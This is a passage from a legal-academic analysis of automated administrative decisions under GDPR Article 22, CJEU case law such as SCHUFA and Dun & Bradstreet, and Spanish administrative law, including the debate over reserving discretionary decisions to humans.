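A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated her score. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against the company, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of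 Justice whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

If the answer had been no, she would have had very little protection, because the bank that took the final decision generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, said it had not made a decision.

In its judgment of 7 December 2023, the Court held that a decision under Article 22 can include the calculation of a probability. The calculation was plainly profiling, and so automated. The Wiesbaden court had found that a loan applicant with an insufficient score was refused in almost all cases, so the score itself significantly affected the woman. The Court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

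The Court did not say how strongly a bank must rely on a score to meet its test, and Helbing notes that lawyers have criticised it for this. In this case, the outcome depended on how often a bad score led to a refusal, not on whether the bank approved everyone with a good one.

SCHUFA concerned private companies and contracts, but its reasoning seems to fit public bodies when one organization produces a result and another acts on it. For example, a ministry runs BOSCO, and electricity companies act on its results. If a company refuses the discount whenever BOSCO returns a negative result, that result may well be the decision. BOSCO applies written rules and calculates no probability, but Article 22 does not depend on the type of program.

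Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La actuación administrativa algorítmica*, uses "decision" for any algorithmic result that influences, guides or supports what an authority does, and cites SCHUFA for a broad concept of this kind. He is right that an output can decide the outcome for someone even if procedural law classes it as a preparatory step. But his definition would be too broad as a reading of Article 22, because almost any output an official reads has some influence, and the Court required much more than that.

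The hypothetical fraud model flagged 6,500 people, of whom 4,900 were compliant. An official who stops payments to everyone flagged draws strongly on the flag. If the official instead asks for bank statements, hears the person's explanation and stops payments because of undeclared wages, the flag has only prompted the investigation. Cases between these two are harder to classify. Suppose an official reads the statements and, when they are ambiguous, stops payments if the score is above 80. The score then determines the outcome of every ambiguous case. Under SCHUFA, there is a good argument that those decisions to stop payments are solely automated, even though the official decided the clear cases personally.

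### What the person can ask to know

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask whether an organisation has taken such a decision about them. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to know the decision's significance and likely consequences. The Court of Justice explained what this requires in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025.

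A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found her not creditworthy enough. The company that made the assessment, now part of Dun & Bradstreet, cited trade secrecy when she asked how it worked. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough for her to understand which of her data the company had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company did not have to disclose the algorithm. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

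For a rule-based refusal, an explanation of this kind can be very effective. The regional government could write to Ana: "We multiplied your monthly wage of €1,050 by 14 and obtained €14,700. You would have qualified with an income below €14,000." She would see the mistake immediately, without needing to see any code. The explanation is less useful with a statistical model. If Ana learns that her score would have stayed below the threshold without two cash deposits, she knows what to explain, but not whether the model is right to treat such deposits as suspicious.

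A company cannot refuse to answer simply by citing trade secrets. It must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides what the person may see. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide information that complied.

The GDPR expressly guarantees this explanation only for decisions covered by Article 22. An authority that classes its refusals as human decisions can therefore argue that Ana has no right to know the logic behind the program's proposal. Because this gives the authority a reason to have an official sign each refusal, courts have reason to ask what that official did. National law may still require the authority to state its reasons.

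### Four procedures put to the test

Suppose the head of Ana's provincial office receives 400 proposed refusals at eight in the morning and has signed them all by noon. That allows 36 seconds for each, too little to open the file and compare the payslips with the rule. The refusals are solely automated if nobody else has looked at the files, but not if a technician checked each one beforehand and had the power to change the proposal. Helbing considers the stage at which the review takes place irrelevant, which suits public offices, where the person who signs is often not the one who studied the file.

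In another office, a clerk checks only what goes into the program, confirming that the wage on the screen matches the payslip. The program does the rest. Helbing does not count preparatory work of this kind, such as scanning documents, as human involvement when the person doing it has no power to decide. The clerk's check would not catch the faulty multiplication by 14.

The answer is less certain if the clerk also has to determine whether Ana's brother belongs to her household. That classification may settle the case, since only simple arithmetic follows. The refusal then arguably does not rest *solely* on automated processing, because a person assessed the decisive fact. But nobody looked at the outcome, so an error in the arithmetic would reach Ana unnoticed. An authority that wants to be safe should treat such refusals as solely automated and make sure a law authorises them.

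When a model filters applications before officials see them, a description of the whole procedure can obscure the decisions made without a person. Suppose 1,000 households apply for a grant to insulate their homes. A model rejects 700 applications as unlikely to qualify, and officials study the other 300 carefully. The authority can truthfully say that experienced staff examine applications and award every grant, but no person was involved in the 700 rejections.

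In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale analyse multi-stage profiling procedures like this one. They point out that a procedure can have adequate human input in general and still be fully automated for some of the people in it. It is also unclear whether the significance of the effects depends on what could happen to anyone the model scores, or only on what did happen to each person. In the example, the model exposes all 1,000 households to rejection and rejects 700. Binns and Veale doubt that courts and regulators will find an interpretation that is clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases.

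It seems fairly clear, though, that the decision counts as solely automated for the 700 households. No human decision follows when the filter rejects an application, and losing the grant is a legal effect. Helbing writes that automated pre-selection normally only prepares a later human decision and does not reach the threshold of significance, but that is true only of the applications that get through. A system that approves the straightforward applications and sends only the doubtful ones to an official is less of a problem, because a person still makes every refusal.

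A score may also only rank files. Helbing regards ranking as decision support, provided that the selection is not itself the final decision. If officials examine every file on its merits, a file's place in the queue usually affects only how long the applicant waits. But in an office that handles 40 files a day, the applicant in position 2,000 waits ten working weeks. For a family without an income, that delay may be long enough to count as a significant effect.

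The order matters much more when the money can run out. Suppose the insulation fund contains €600,000 and each grant is worth €3,000. Officials work down the list and approve every household that meets the conditions, until they have awarded 200 grants. The next household is just as eligible but receives nothing. An official examined each successful application and nobody made an error, but the score determined which eligible households missed out. Binns and Veale warn that automation early in a procedure can close off outcomes before a person becomes involved. In this case the ranking should count as the decision.

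### Duties that remain when a person decides

An authority whose officials play a real part in the decision avoids the prohibition in Article 22, but the rest of the GDPR still applies. The authority needs a legal basis for using the data. Under Article 5, the data must be accurate, the processing must be fair, and the authority must be able to show that it complies. In the Dutch scenario in which Avola applies the correct rule to out-of-date information, the city would have an accuracy problem even if a caseworker had considered the recommendation carefully.

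Levitina lists further duties. Articles 24 and 25 require organisational and technical measures, with data protection designed into the procedure from the start. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before certain high-risk processing, including systematic and extensive evaluations of people on which an organisation bases decisions with legal effects. This provision does not contain the word "solely", so an official's involvement does not exempt the authority from assessing a scoring system. People may also object, under Article 21, to profiling that only prepares a decision, although an authority can continue if it has compelling grounds.

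Levitina mainly criticises the GDPR for demanding meaningful intervention without setting quality requirements for the decisions people make. She wants organisations to specify what qualifications reviewers need and to evaluate their performance, including when they want to show that a decision is not solely automated. This seems right, because an authority that claims its officials decide should be able to prove it with more than a record of who is formally responsible.

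### The proposed new Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. The proposal would replace the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed when specific conditions are met. It would also make clear that a solely automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

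The Council, which represents the member states' governments, resisted the change of approach. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed an early Council text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the text appeared to have removed the changes to the article's structure. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) reports that by May the Council had restored the "right not to be subject" and moved the point about contracts to recital 38, in the explanatory preamble. The Council's draft also tasked the European Data Protection Board with specifying criteria for decisions based on profiling. Barczentewicz, whose research centre had supported much of the Commission's package, objects that this leaves too much to the regulators.

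The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, still included Recital 38, which adds that a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should use the least intrusive one. The point about contracts would change little for public bodies, because they rely on authorisation by law. Criteria from the Board could matter more to them if those criteria covered what an official must do for a decision not to be solely automated.

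Since 5 February 2026, UK law has been much more permissive than the EU's GDPR, allowing significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data.

The EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Four days later, the European Parliament still had no position, and negotiations cannot begin without one. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The separate Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026, amended the AI Act but not Article 22 of the GDPR. The proposed rewrite of Article 22 is not law, so authorities and courts continue to apply the existing article as the Court of Justice interpreted it in SCHUFA.

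## Assisted and automated action in Spanish administrative law

Spanish administrative law has its own test for automated decisions. Under Article 41 of Law 40/2015, the statute on the organisation and operation of Spain's public sector, an action is automated if no public employee intervened directly. The GDPR test is whether a person had a meaningful part in the decision. A head of office who signs 400 refusals in a morning without opening a file has no meaningful part in them, but it is much less clear whether she has "intervened directly". If she has, the duties in Article 41 do not apply, because they cover only automated action.

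### The definition in Article 41

Article 41 of Law 40/2015 covers any act or step in an administrative procedure that a public administration carries out entirely by electronic means and without the direct intervention of a public employee. The law sets common rules for all Spanish administrations, so the definition applies to Ana's regional government as well as to ministries.

The words "entirely by electronic means" do not limit which technology an authority may use. Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico (2025), in *Propuesta normativa sobre la actuación administrativa automatizada*, point out that the law neither defines electronic means nor restricts how autonomous they may be. An authority could therefore automate with a statistical model as well as with written rules. They add that authorities have mainly automated simple tasks, such as issuing a receipt for an application or checking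 an applicant's data, and have usually used rules to do so.

Article 41 covers only actions that belong to a procedure, so it excludes a chatbot that answers questions about parking. More importantly, it excludes any action taken before a procedure begins. For example, a model might rank thousands of homes, with nobody involved, to decide which ones inspectors will visit. That ranking is automatic in the ordinary sense, but Article 41 doesn't apply because no procedure against any owner exists yet.

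Lawyers used to be troubled by acts without direct human intervention, because they thought of an administrative act as the work of a person holding a post. Cerrillo Martínez reports that they now widely accept such acts, since the statute provides for them. The act still belongs to an administrative body headed by a person, and people still specify and maintain the program. The test of direct intervention also seems to apply to each act separately, so the seafarers' institute's decisions are automated even when they rely on an employee's earlier work.

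The rule originated in Law 11/2007, on citizens' electronic access to public services, which followed a model in the 2003 tax code. It applied to the central administration, and several regions copied it. Law 40/2015 extended it to all public administrations and changed the definition. The 2007 law referred to a suitably programmed system that acts without needing a person in each case, whereas the current definition depends on whether an employee has intervened. If a program produces finished refusals and an official signs them in batches, a lawyer could have argued under the old wording that the system did not need the official. Under the current wording, the authority can answer that the official intervened by signing.

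### Duties before the first automated decision

Before automating, the authority must name the body or bodies responsible for the system's specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control and, where appropriate, for auditing the system and its source code. It must also name the body responsible for the decisions if someone appeals. Under Article 42, an electronic seal or a secure verification code replaces the official's signature.

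These duties require an authority to say who is responsible, but they set no standard for the work. An authority can comply without fixing an acceptable error rate or a date for the next test, and the words "where appropriate" leave open whether anyone audits the code. Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico also note that the legislation contains no criteria for choosing which decisions to automate.

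Article 13 of Royal Decree 203/2021, the regulation that develops the statute, allows a central government body to automate an action only if the head of the competent body authorises it by resolution. The body must publish the resolution on its electronic office (*sede electrónica*), the official website through which it deals with the public. The resolution must state which appeals are available, where to lodge them and by when, and must establish suitable measures to protect people's rights and legitimate interests. This part of the article does not bind regional governments. For town councils, Article 13 refers to a separate decree on the secretaries, auditors and treasurers of local government.

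According to Cerrillo Martínez, Article 11 of the same regulation requires every electronic office to include an up-to-date list of automated actions. Each entry must describe how the system is designed and works, the accountability arrangements, and the data used to configure and train it. If authorities completed these entries properly, the public would learn much more than the names of the responsible bodies.

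Huergo Lora finds the publicity rules weak. The resolution does not have to appear in an official gazette, which people can search easily, and the decision does not have to state that a program produced it. Some bodies do more than the rules require. The official state gazette carries a resolution on social security (BOE, 2024) and one on the electronic documents that record ships' crews (BOE, 2025). According to Huergo Lora, the Autoridad Portuaria de Barcelona's *Instrucción reguladora del uso del sistema de actuación administrativa automatizada* (2023) is one of the few published instructions that require automated acts to be identified as automated.

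He also objects that questions of this importance should not be left to a regulation, and the GDPR partly supports him. A law that authorises solely automated decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards, including the three rights that the SCHUFA judgment requires. Article 41 requires only that the authority name the responsible bodies, and Article 13 leaves the safeguards to each resolution. It is doubtful whether that is enough. An authority's legal position would be stronger if the law on the particular benefit gave applicants those three rights.

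### Two refusals of the same allowance

Suppose a central government agency pays Ana's allowance, so that Article 13 applies, and the program multiplies every monthly wage by 14. Ana receives a refusal bearing the agency's electronic seal. Her neighbour Luis earns the same wage and receives an identically worded refusal, but an official signed his after the same program proposed it.

| | Ana: automated refusal | Luis: signed refusal |
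|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | A prior resolution by the head of the competent body | None for the program; the official's ordinary competence is enough |
| Publicity | The resolution and a list entry on the electronic office | None; the file usually does not mention the program |
| Supervision of the program | Bodies named in advance | Nobody need be named |
| Reasons | The facts and the law, plus the GDPR's explanation of the logic | The facts and the law |
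| Appeal | Ordinary appeals, which the resolution must list | Ordinary appeals |
| Who answers | The body named for appeals | The body that issued the decision |

The row on supervision is the most troubling. The system that refused Ana has a named supervisor, but no official has looked at her case. An official handles Luis's case, but the agency may have put nobody in charge of checking the program. If the official notices the mistake, she can correct his file. But if the agency uses the program only for proposals, Article 41 does not require it to name anyone to correct the code for the other 3,000 applicants.

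The duty to give reasons applies to both refusals. Under Article 35 of Law 39/2015, the general statute on administrative procedure, an authority must briefly state the facts and legal grounds for certain acts, including those that limit rights or legitimate interests and those it adopts under discretionary powers. Notin's *Necesidad de motivación e invalidez de los actos administrativos* (2021) points out that these general rules still apply to decisions based on algorithms, even where special rules are scarce. A letter that says only "you do not meet the requirements" is therefore inadequate, whether an official or a system wrote it.

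An authority may also adopt someone else's report as its reasons if it incorporates the report into the decision. Tahirí Moreno suggests doing the same with algorithmic outputs by attaching an account of how the system works, the data it used and the steps it followed. This would work well for a program of written rules, but for a statistical model it would explain only the score. Tahirí Moreno writes that if a system cannot supply what a statement of reasons needs, the authority should not use it where it could harm the person concerned.

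Under Spain's non-binding Digital Rights Charter of 2021, people should receive an explanation when an authority departs from what an automated or intelligent system proposed. This could expose favouritism, such as an official overriding the system to help a friend. But if an authority required reasons only for departures, officials would have less to write when they followed the proposal, which would make agreement the easier choice.

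The two neighbours can appeal to the same courts, which have the same powers in both cases, including access to the program when they need it to judge whether the decision is lawful. The same compensation rules also apply. The administration pays directly for harm that a person has no legal duty to bear, whether the service worked normally or badly. It must then recover the money from any employee who acted with intent or gross negligence.

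Huergo Lora notes that officials who treat a case as less serious than a risk assessment system did may fear being held personally responsible if the harm then occurs. This gives the system's advisory output a certain binding effect, even though no rule makes it binding.

### Preparing a decision and justifying it

Should the duties that protect Ana also protect Luis? Huergo Lora thinks the law already treats Luis's refusal correctly. In his view, an authority needs no special legal rule to use a computer system, including AI, as long as it uses the system to prepare decisions and not to justify them.

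He starts from the fact that administrative legislation rarely regulates the tools officials use. Law 39/2015, for instance, lets an authority establish the relevant facts by any lawful means of evidence. A decision's lawfulness depends on the norm that governs it, so officials need no separate permission to use a tool that leaves that norm's conditions unchanged. A new norm is needed when technology changes something that defines administrative action. Article 41 is necessary because the legislation assumes that people make the decisions, and removing the official changes that.

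His example is an illegal discharge into a river, where the authority may find the polluter with AI, drones or chemical analysis. The fine is lawful because the authority has established that the firm discharged waste without permission, and "the AI proposed it" is not a ground for a fine. Similarly, an official can't defend a decision by saying that a language model wrote it.

In Luis's case, the argument means that the agency cannot defend a wrong refusal by citing the program. But if he had actually earned €16,000, the refusal would stand even if the official had signed it without reading it. For regulated powers, the distinction between preparing and justifying a decision therefore protects the correct result but does not ensure that the official took part in reaching it.

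Huergo Lora's distinction is harder to apply when the statement of reasons only restates the system's output. Suppose a prison refuses leave because the prisoner "presents a high risk of reoffending", based only on a high RisCanvi score. The score is then the justification for the refusal, although the decision never mentions it. A judge applying the distinction therefore has to look for grounds that would support the decision without the score, such as a record that the prisoner failed to return from an earlier leave. If the authority relies on the score itself as evidence of risk, the prisoner cannot dispute it without knowing that it exists. Since these systems usually leave no trace in the file, the distinction is often impossible to check in the cases where it matters most.

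### When officials follow the output

Tahirí Moreno argues that these outputs are more than aids, because systems that assess facts and steer what officials do can settle a case in practice. In his view, an official who simply validates the result with a signature has not really intervened. He wants the legislature to widen Article 41 to cover such decisions, as well as algorithmic work done before a procedure begins.

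He also argues that an output produced within a procedure is itself an administrative act, classically defined as a declaration of will, judgement, knowledge or desire that the administration makes in exercising a power. An output that ends the procedure is a final decision, and one that contributes to a final decision is a preparatory act. In both cases, it belongs in the file. The classification is debatable, because a program's proposal is hardly a declaration by the administration before an official adopts it. But the case for keeping the output in the file does not depend on the classification. The file could record which program the official used, what it proposed and whether the official changed the result, so that Luis would at least know what to ask about.

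The sharpest disagreement is about how to choose whom to inspect. Huergo Lora replies that an inspection is not a penalty, and he sees no reason to require extra safeguards for a choice that an authority could make by hand without them. Under the traditional rules, nobody can appeal separately against the opening of penalty proceedings, and a fine for a proven infringement is valid even if other offenders were not inspected.

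Tahirí Moreno thinks the worst outcome is that the system correctly identifies an offender, who is then penalised as a result of a discriminatory selection. He thinks the old reason for leaving this stage unreviewed no longer applies, because people can examine a program's criteria and data, which they could not do with an official's hunch. He relies on a Supreme Court judgment of 25 September 2023, which held that a civil servant under preliminary investigation already has the rights of an interested party. He takes these to include access to the file. But investigating one named person is very different from using a model to scan thousands of homes, and the court did not have to decide whether the same rights apply there.

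If a model sent inspectors only to homes whose owners have foreign surnames, they might find 40 illegal tourist lets. All 40 fines would rest on proven infringements, but owners with Spanish surnames who committed the same infringement would not be inspected. This is plainly discriminatory, and Huergo Lora's reply does not address it. Tahirí Moreno's remedy would not reveal it either, because an owner who found a score in the file would see only their own. Someone would have to compare selection rates between groups to detect the discrimination, which is a task for system-level supervision.

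Huergo Lora observes that officials find it easier to confirm a system's proposal than to write a different decision, and he recognises that this raises the question of whether the rules on automated decisions should apply, under both Article 41 and the GDPR. He reads SCHUFA as covering decisions on which a system had a determining influence. He worries that if courts annul decisions because an impact assessment is missing or an algorithm is unpublished, public employees will avoid useful tools. That could happen, but as long as using a program leaves no trace, they may just as easily keep using it without mentioning it.

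If an official signs a system's refusal without reading it, the refusal is solely automated under the GDPR and needs a law that authorises it. The authority could try to invoke Article 41, but it has adopted no resolution, named no supervisor and treated the decision as human throughout. The refusal may therefore lack both a real human decision and the authorisation required for an automated one.

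A Spanish court's response to the missing resolution is hard to predict. Under Law 39/2015, a defect of form invalidates an act only if the act lacks something essential to its purpose or leaves the person unable to defend themselves. An applicant who earned too much would gain little from an annulment, since the agency could immediately refuse again. Yet Huergo Lora notes that challenges over faults in hearings and public consultations often succeed in Spain, even when a proper consultation would clearly have changed nothing.

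### Whether the program is a regulation

Andrés Boix Palop, another Spanish administrative lawyer, puts the objection differently in his 2020 article *Los algoritmos son reglamentos* ("Algorithms are regulations"). In Cerrillo Martínez's summary, authors who take this view hold that an algorithm functions as a regulation. The authority should therefore adopt it through the procedure for making regulations and publish it as a legal norm, and people should be able to challenge it in court as one.

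This would help in the case of the multiplication by 14. During the public consultation, a trade union might notice that some employers pay in twelve instalments. An association could challenge the rule directly, without waiting for a refused applicant to go to court. A successful challenge would remove the error for everybody, which an individual appeal does not do.

To change the 14 to a 12, the agency would also have to go through the full procedure for amending a regulation, although a programmer could correct the line in an afternoon. The procedure would make even less sense for a statistical model, since each retraining may change thousands of numerical weights on which no member of the public could usefully comment.

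Huergo Lora replied, also in 2020, that "algorithms are algorithms and regulations are regulations". A program may assist the administration, supplement norms or make decisions more objective without becoming a norm itself. The Supreme Court similarly classed the BOSCO program as a tool. But Huergo Lora concedes part of the objection in his later national report. If an authority automated a discretionary decision, he writes, whoever wrote the program would make the choice. This would resemble inserting a new norm between the statute and the individual decision, and that *would* need a legal basis.

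This leaves programs that apply fixed rules, and even they can contain choices. Suppose the norm on Ana's allowance counts everyone who "lives in" the household, without saying how many nights that takes. A programmer sets the minimum at three nights a week, and from then on every calculation counts Ana's brother, who sleeps there four nights a week, as a member of the household. No norm contains that threshold, and no official chose it for Ana's case. Boix Palop's thesis is most convincing in cases like this.

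Cerrillo Martínez thinks there is probably no single answer, because algorithms differ in their purpose and in how much they add. The second criterion works well in the example, where the three-night threshold adds something to the norm but multiplying a wage by the number of instalments does not. The authority could adopt and publish the threshold as a rule that people could challenge, and leave the rest of the code to its programmers.

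### Assisted action in the courts

Spanish law gives assisted action its own definition in the justice system, but not in the administration in general. Articles 56 to 58 of Royal Decree-law 6/2023, in the consolidated text published by BOE (2023), distinguish automated from assisted actions and regulate both.

Article 56 defines automated action in nearly the same way as the 2007 law, as action produced by a suitably programmed system that needs no human intervention in each case. It limits automation to procedural steps and simple decisions that require no legal interpretation. Its examples include numbering the pages of a file, issuing copies and declaring that a judgment has become final. Court systems must make it possible to identify, trace and justify automated actions, to perform the same actions without automation, and to reverse automated actions already taken.

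Under Article 57, an action is assisted when the system generates a full or partial draft of a complex document, possibly using algorithms, and the draft may support a judicial or procedural decision. The draft can never be a decision by itself. The system may generate it only when the user wants it, and the user must be able to change it freely and completely. The judge, prosecutor or court clerk with the power to decide must validate the final text under their own responsibility and sign it as the law requires.

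Article 41 has no equivalent to the rule that drafts appear only when the user wants them. That rule lets a judge read the file and form a view before seeing what the system suggests. Without it, the official who handles Luis's application may find the proposed refusal already on the screen when she opens the case.

Article 58 also requires public, objective criteria for decisions and a record of the decisions taken at each moment, for both assisted and automated actions. Under a comparable rule for the administration, the agency would have to publish how its program calculates income, even if an official signed every refusal.

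In other respects the rules for the courts are no stricter. The decree-law does not define "validate", so a judge who only glances at a draft before approving it appears to comply just as much as one who checks every paragraph. These articles do not expressly require the court to tell the parties that a system wrote the first draft. Article 41 requires an authority to name the bodies that specify, supervise and check a system, but Article 58 says only that a national technical committee may carry out those tasks.

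### What the courts have decided so far

Huergo Lora's report, which covers case law up to September 2025, cites no Spanish judgment on whether a decision counts as automated when a system produced it and an official merely signed it. He also knew of no judgment annulling administrative action because the safeguards for such systems were missing, although he expected one eventually. This is partly because the use of these systems leaves no trace in the file. For example, companies challenge decisions of the competition authority, which presumably used its detection system in some of those cases, but the arguments in court do not address the system.

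The closest ruling concerns an output that no official signed. In the first BOSCO judgment, according to Tahirí Moreno, the court treated the program's result as an administrative act for which the ministry, not the electricity company that ran the check, was responsible. Yet the rules on the discount sent dissatisfied applicants to the consumer complaints service, as if their dispute were with a business.

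## Whether discretionary decisions must be left to people

Article 41 of Law 40/2015 does not distinguish between regulated and discretionary powers, so Huergo Lora concludes that an authority could in theory automate either. Many Spanish lawyers nevertheless think that people should make discretionary decisions, a thesis they call the "reserve of humanity" (*reserva de humanidad*). Its defenders give different reasons, which affect how much automation it rules out.

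### The thesis and its premises

Juli Ponce Solé, professor of administrative law at the University of Barcelona, introduced the expression into the Spanish debate on AI in 2019. In *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial* (2024), he describes the reserve as a human decision to exclude AI from areas where its use would be inadequate under the rule of law. He compares it to the existing rule that only career civil servants may exercise certain public powers, because their secure status protects their impartiality.

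He argues that an authority should not fully automate a decision that leaves it a margin of appreciation, whether the criteria are political, economic, aesthetic or technical. This includes decisions that apply vague legal concepts requiring a value judgement. His thesis concerns only full automation, so officials may use AI as support in any decision. He wants a statute to prohibit such automation expressly, but accepts exceptions if a statute provides for them and justifies why they respect good administration. He also limits the thesis to the "current state of the art", which for him meant early 2024.

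The argument has four premises:

1. Discretion obliges an authority to weigh the relevant interests in each individual case.
2. The right to good administration obliges it to do so with due care. It must obtain the necessary information, give each relevant factor its proper weight, ignore irrelevant ones, hear the person affected and give reasons.
3. Machines lack what this takes. Fixed rules cannot adapt to the case, and statistical systems have no empathy, cannot make sensible conjectures and cannot justify their results.
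4. While that remains so, the precautionary principle favours keeping the decision in human hands.

Suppose Ana's regional government also has an emergency fund, from which an office may pay a family up to €1,500 "where its circumstances justify it". Ana's boiler breaks in January, and her neighbour Luis is about to lose his flat. No rule determines whose need is greater, so somebody has to weigh the two.

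### How well the premises hold

The duty to look at the individual case has good support in English law, which forbids a public body to "fetter" its discretion by tying itself to a fixed rule. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade*, the court held that whoever exercises a statutory discretion must not "shut his ears to an application". The English lawyer Paul Craig explains that a body may still follow a policy, provided that applicants can argue against applying it to them.

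Spanish courts do not use this doctrine, but Ponce Solé found a similar case. The law gave the administration discretion in reviewing the prices of certain medicines, and a royal decree reduced the review to an automatic calculation from a single parameter. The Supreme Court annulled that provision on 28 October 2015. The case did not depend on AI, so the objection applies to any formula that replaces a judgement the legislature asked for.

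A rule-based program for the emergency fund would have the same defect. If its list covered boilers and rent but not funerals, it would refuse a family that could not bury a relative, without anyone having considered the case. A current language model can read the family's letter and respond to circumstances that no programmer listed. Its weakness is that it may give different answers to two letters that describe the same need in different words.

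The claim about conjectures is outdated. Ponce Solé argues that machines can deduce from rules or generalise from data, but cannot perform "abduction", which means inferring a plausible explanation from incomplete facts. Current language models routinely suggest such explanations. If a model learns that Ana's bank account received €3,000 in the week she stopped insuring her car, it will probably suggest that she sold the car and recommend asking for the sale contract. The suggestion is just as useful to the office even if philosophers dispute whether it is true abduction.

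Empathy is the most contested part of the argument. Ponce Solé describes it as understanding other people's difficulties and adapting one's behaviour to them, but also as sharing their feelings. He argues that it is legally relevant because of the duty of due care, since poverty, disability or an understandable mistake may be a relevant factor, and because of the Civil Code, which requires equity to play a part in applying norms. He writes that machines can only imitate empathy because they do not fall ill, age or die.

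Tahirí Moreno replies that nobody has a right to an empathetic decision. Officials must follow the law, but they have no legal duty to feel anything. Huergo Lora adds that "empathy" can be a cover for tailored solutions that owe more to political or personal pressure than to empathy. Ponce Solé anticipates part of this objection by distinguishing empathy from sympathy and arguing that considering different perspectives should make an official more impartial. But that defence relies on understanding rather than shared feeling, and a language model can increasingly reproduce understanding in what it writes about a file. If shared feeling were essential, the decisions of a conscientious but cold official would also be defective, yet no rule invalidates them.

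Before refusing Ana, the authority may also have to hear her. Ponce Solé infers that a person must take part whenever a hearing is compulsory, even in a regulated decision. Berning Prieto (2023), in *El uso de sistemas basados en inteligencia artificial por las Administraciones públicas*, cites a 2022 Supreme Court judgment about an applicant who had filled in an online application but had not signed or submitted it. The court held that the administration could not use the program's design to escape its duties. The authority therefore cannot use its software's design to deny Ana a required hearing, but the judgment doesn't establish that only a person can consider what she submits.

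The duty to give reasons is a stronger ground, although language models have changed the problem. Ponce Solé had in mind "black boxes" that produce a result without facts, legal grounds or a criterion for choosing. A language model supplies all three, but if the office asks it for one letter granting Ana the €1,500 and another refusing it, both will probably sound reasonable. So the letter is poor evidence that the considerations in it produced the outcome. People also rationalise, but an official who has to write out the reasons sometimes finds that they don't hold and changes the decision. That check disappears if the model receives the outcome first and only has to justify it.

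Ponce Solé also cites McCann's argument that exercising discretion involves a moral commitment, and that officials who can hide behind a machine's decision will be tempted not to take responsibility for it. This argument does not depend on what machines can do. The premises about machines' abilities, however, are weaker than they were in 2024, and because Ponce Solé tied his thesis to the state of the art, the case for a general prohibition on those grounds is weaker too.

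### Moving the choice into the program

Huergo Lora also opposes fully automating discretionary decisions, but he rejects a "moral" ban of the kind that applies to creating human beings from stem cells. His argument rests instead on a point he conceded in the debate over algorithms as regulations, that whoever writes the program makes the choice. Removing the official does not make the norm more precise, so the program needs further criteria to produce an answer. The discretionary power then works like a regulated one, under a rule that nobody adopted as a norm or published.

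For the emergency fund, a programmer might write a rule that gives a family 40 points for each child and 25 for an eviction notice, and approves every family with at least 70. Ana has two children and gets 80 points, so the fund pays for her boiler. Luis has one child and an eviction notice. He gets 65 points, receives no money and loses his flat. The programmer, rather than the legislature or the head of the office, has decided that a second child counts for more than an eviction notice.

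The argument also applies to systems that learn from data. Huergo Lora writes that AI can provide information, the answer closest to existing practice, or the answer a particular person would probably give. A model trained on ten years of awards would therefore continue the priorities of past officials, even after voters elected a government with different ones. With a language model, part of the choice lies in the instructions. Adding one sentence, such as "give priority to families with children", could change thousands of decisions. Where the instructions give no answer, the model's training influences which need comes first, so publishing the instructions would disclose only part of the rule.

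Eduardo Gamero Casado, another administrative lawyer, sees no objection in principle to automating discretion where no legal rule forbids it. In a passage quoted by Ponce Solé, he argues that discretion exists so that the authority can adapt to the circumstances, and that in some fields designing a suitable system may be the best way to do this. Offices already issue circulars and scoring tables, and a table that officials apply by hand takes the choice away from them just as much as a program does. The displacement argument is therefore more an objection to hidden criteria than to machines. In practice, it is a reason to require that someone with the power to make rules adopt the criteria openly.

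Ponce Solé and Huergo Lora agree on much in practice. Both would let officials use AI to prepare a discretionary decision, and both require a legal basis before a system makes one on its own. Ponce Solé wants a framework statute but does not ask for a separate statute for each system. He relies on Article 18.4 of the Constitution, which requires the law to limit the use of computing to protect people's rights.

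Huergo Lora and Ponce Solé would probably disagree if the regional government published the points table in a decree while the statute still allowed payment "where its circumstances justify it". On Huergo Lora's reasoning, the decree would remove much of the problem because the choice would be public and open to challenge. Ponce Solé would object that the statute still requires individual weighing and that the table prevents it. The medicines judgment supports him, since the rule the court annulled was also public. The enabling norm must therefore rank high enough to change the discretion that the statute created. If parliament put the table in the statute, the power would be regulated, and both could accept automation, subject to Ponce Solé's condition about hearings.

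A 2022 bill in Estonia would have allowed automated discretion if an internal administrative guideline could specify the criteria adequately. Ponce Solé reports that the Estonian lawyer Ivo Pilving objected. Pilving considers the machine's solution only provisional and wants the authority to have both the power and the duty to depart from it when fairness requires.

### The Charter and the regional laws

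The Spanish text closest to the reserve of humanity is the Charter of Digital Rights of July 2021, which a group of experts drafted for the economics ministry. Section XVIII, on dealings with public administrations, reserves discretionary decisions to people unless a legal rule provides for automated decisions with adequate safeguards. It also sets out a right to know about the AI tools used in each procedure, including their data, their margin of error and whether their output decides the case.

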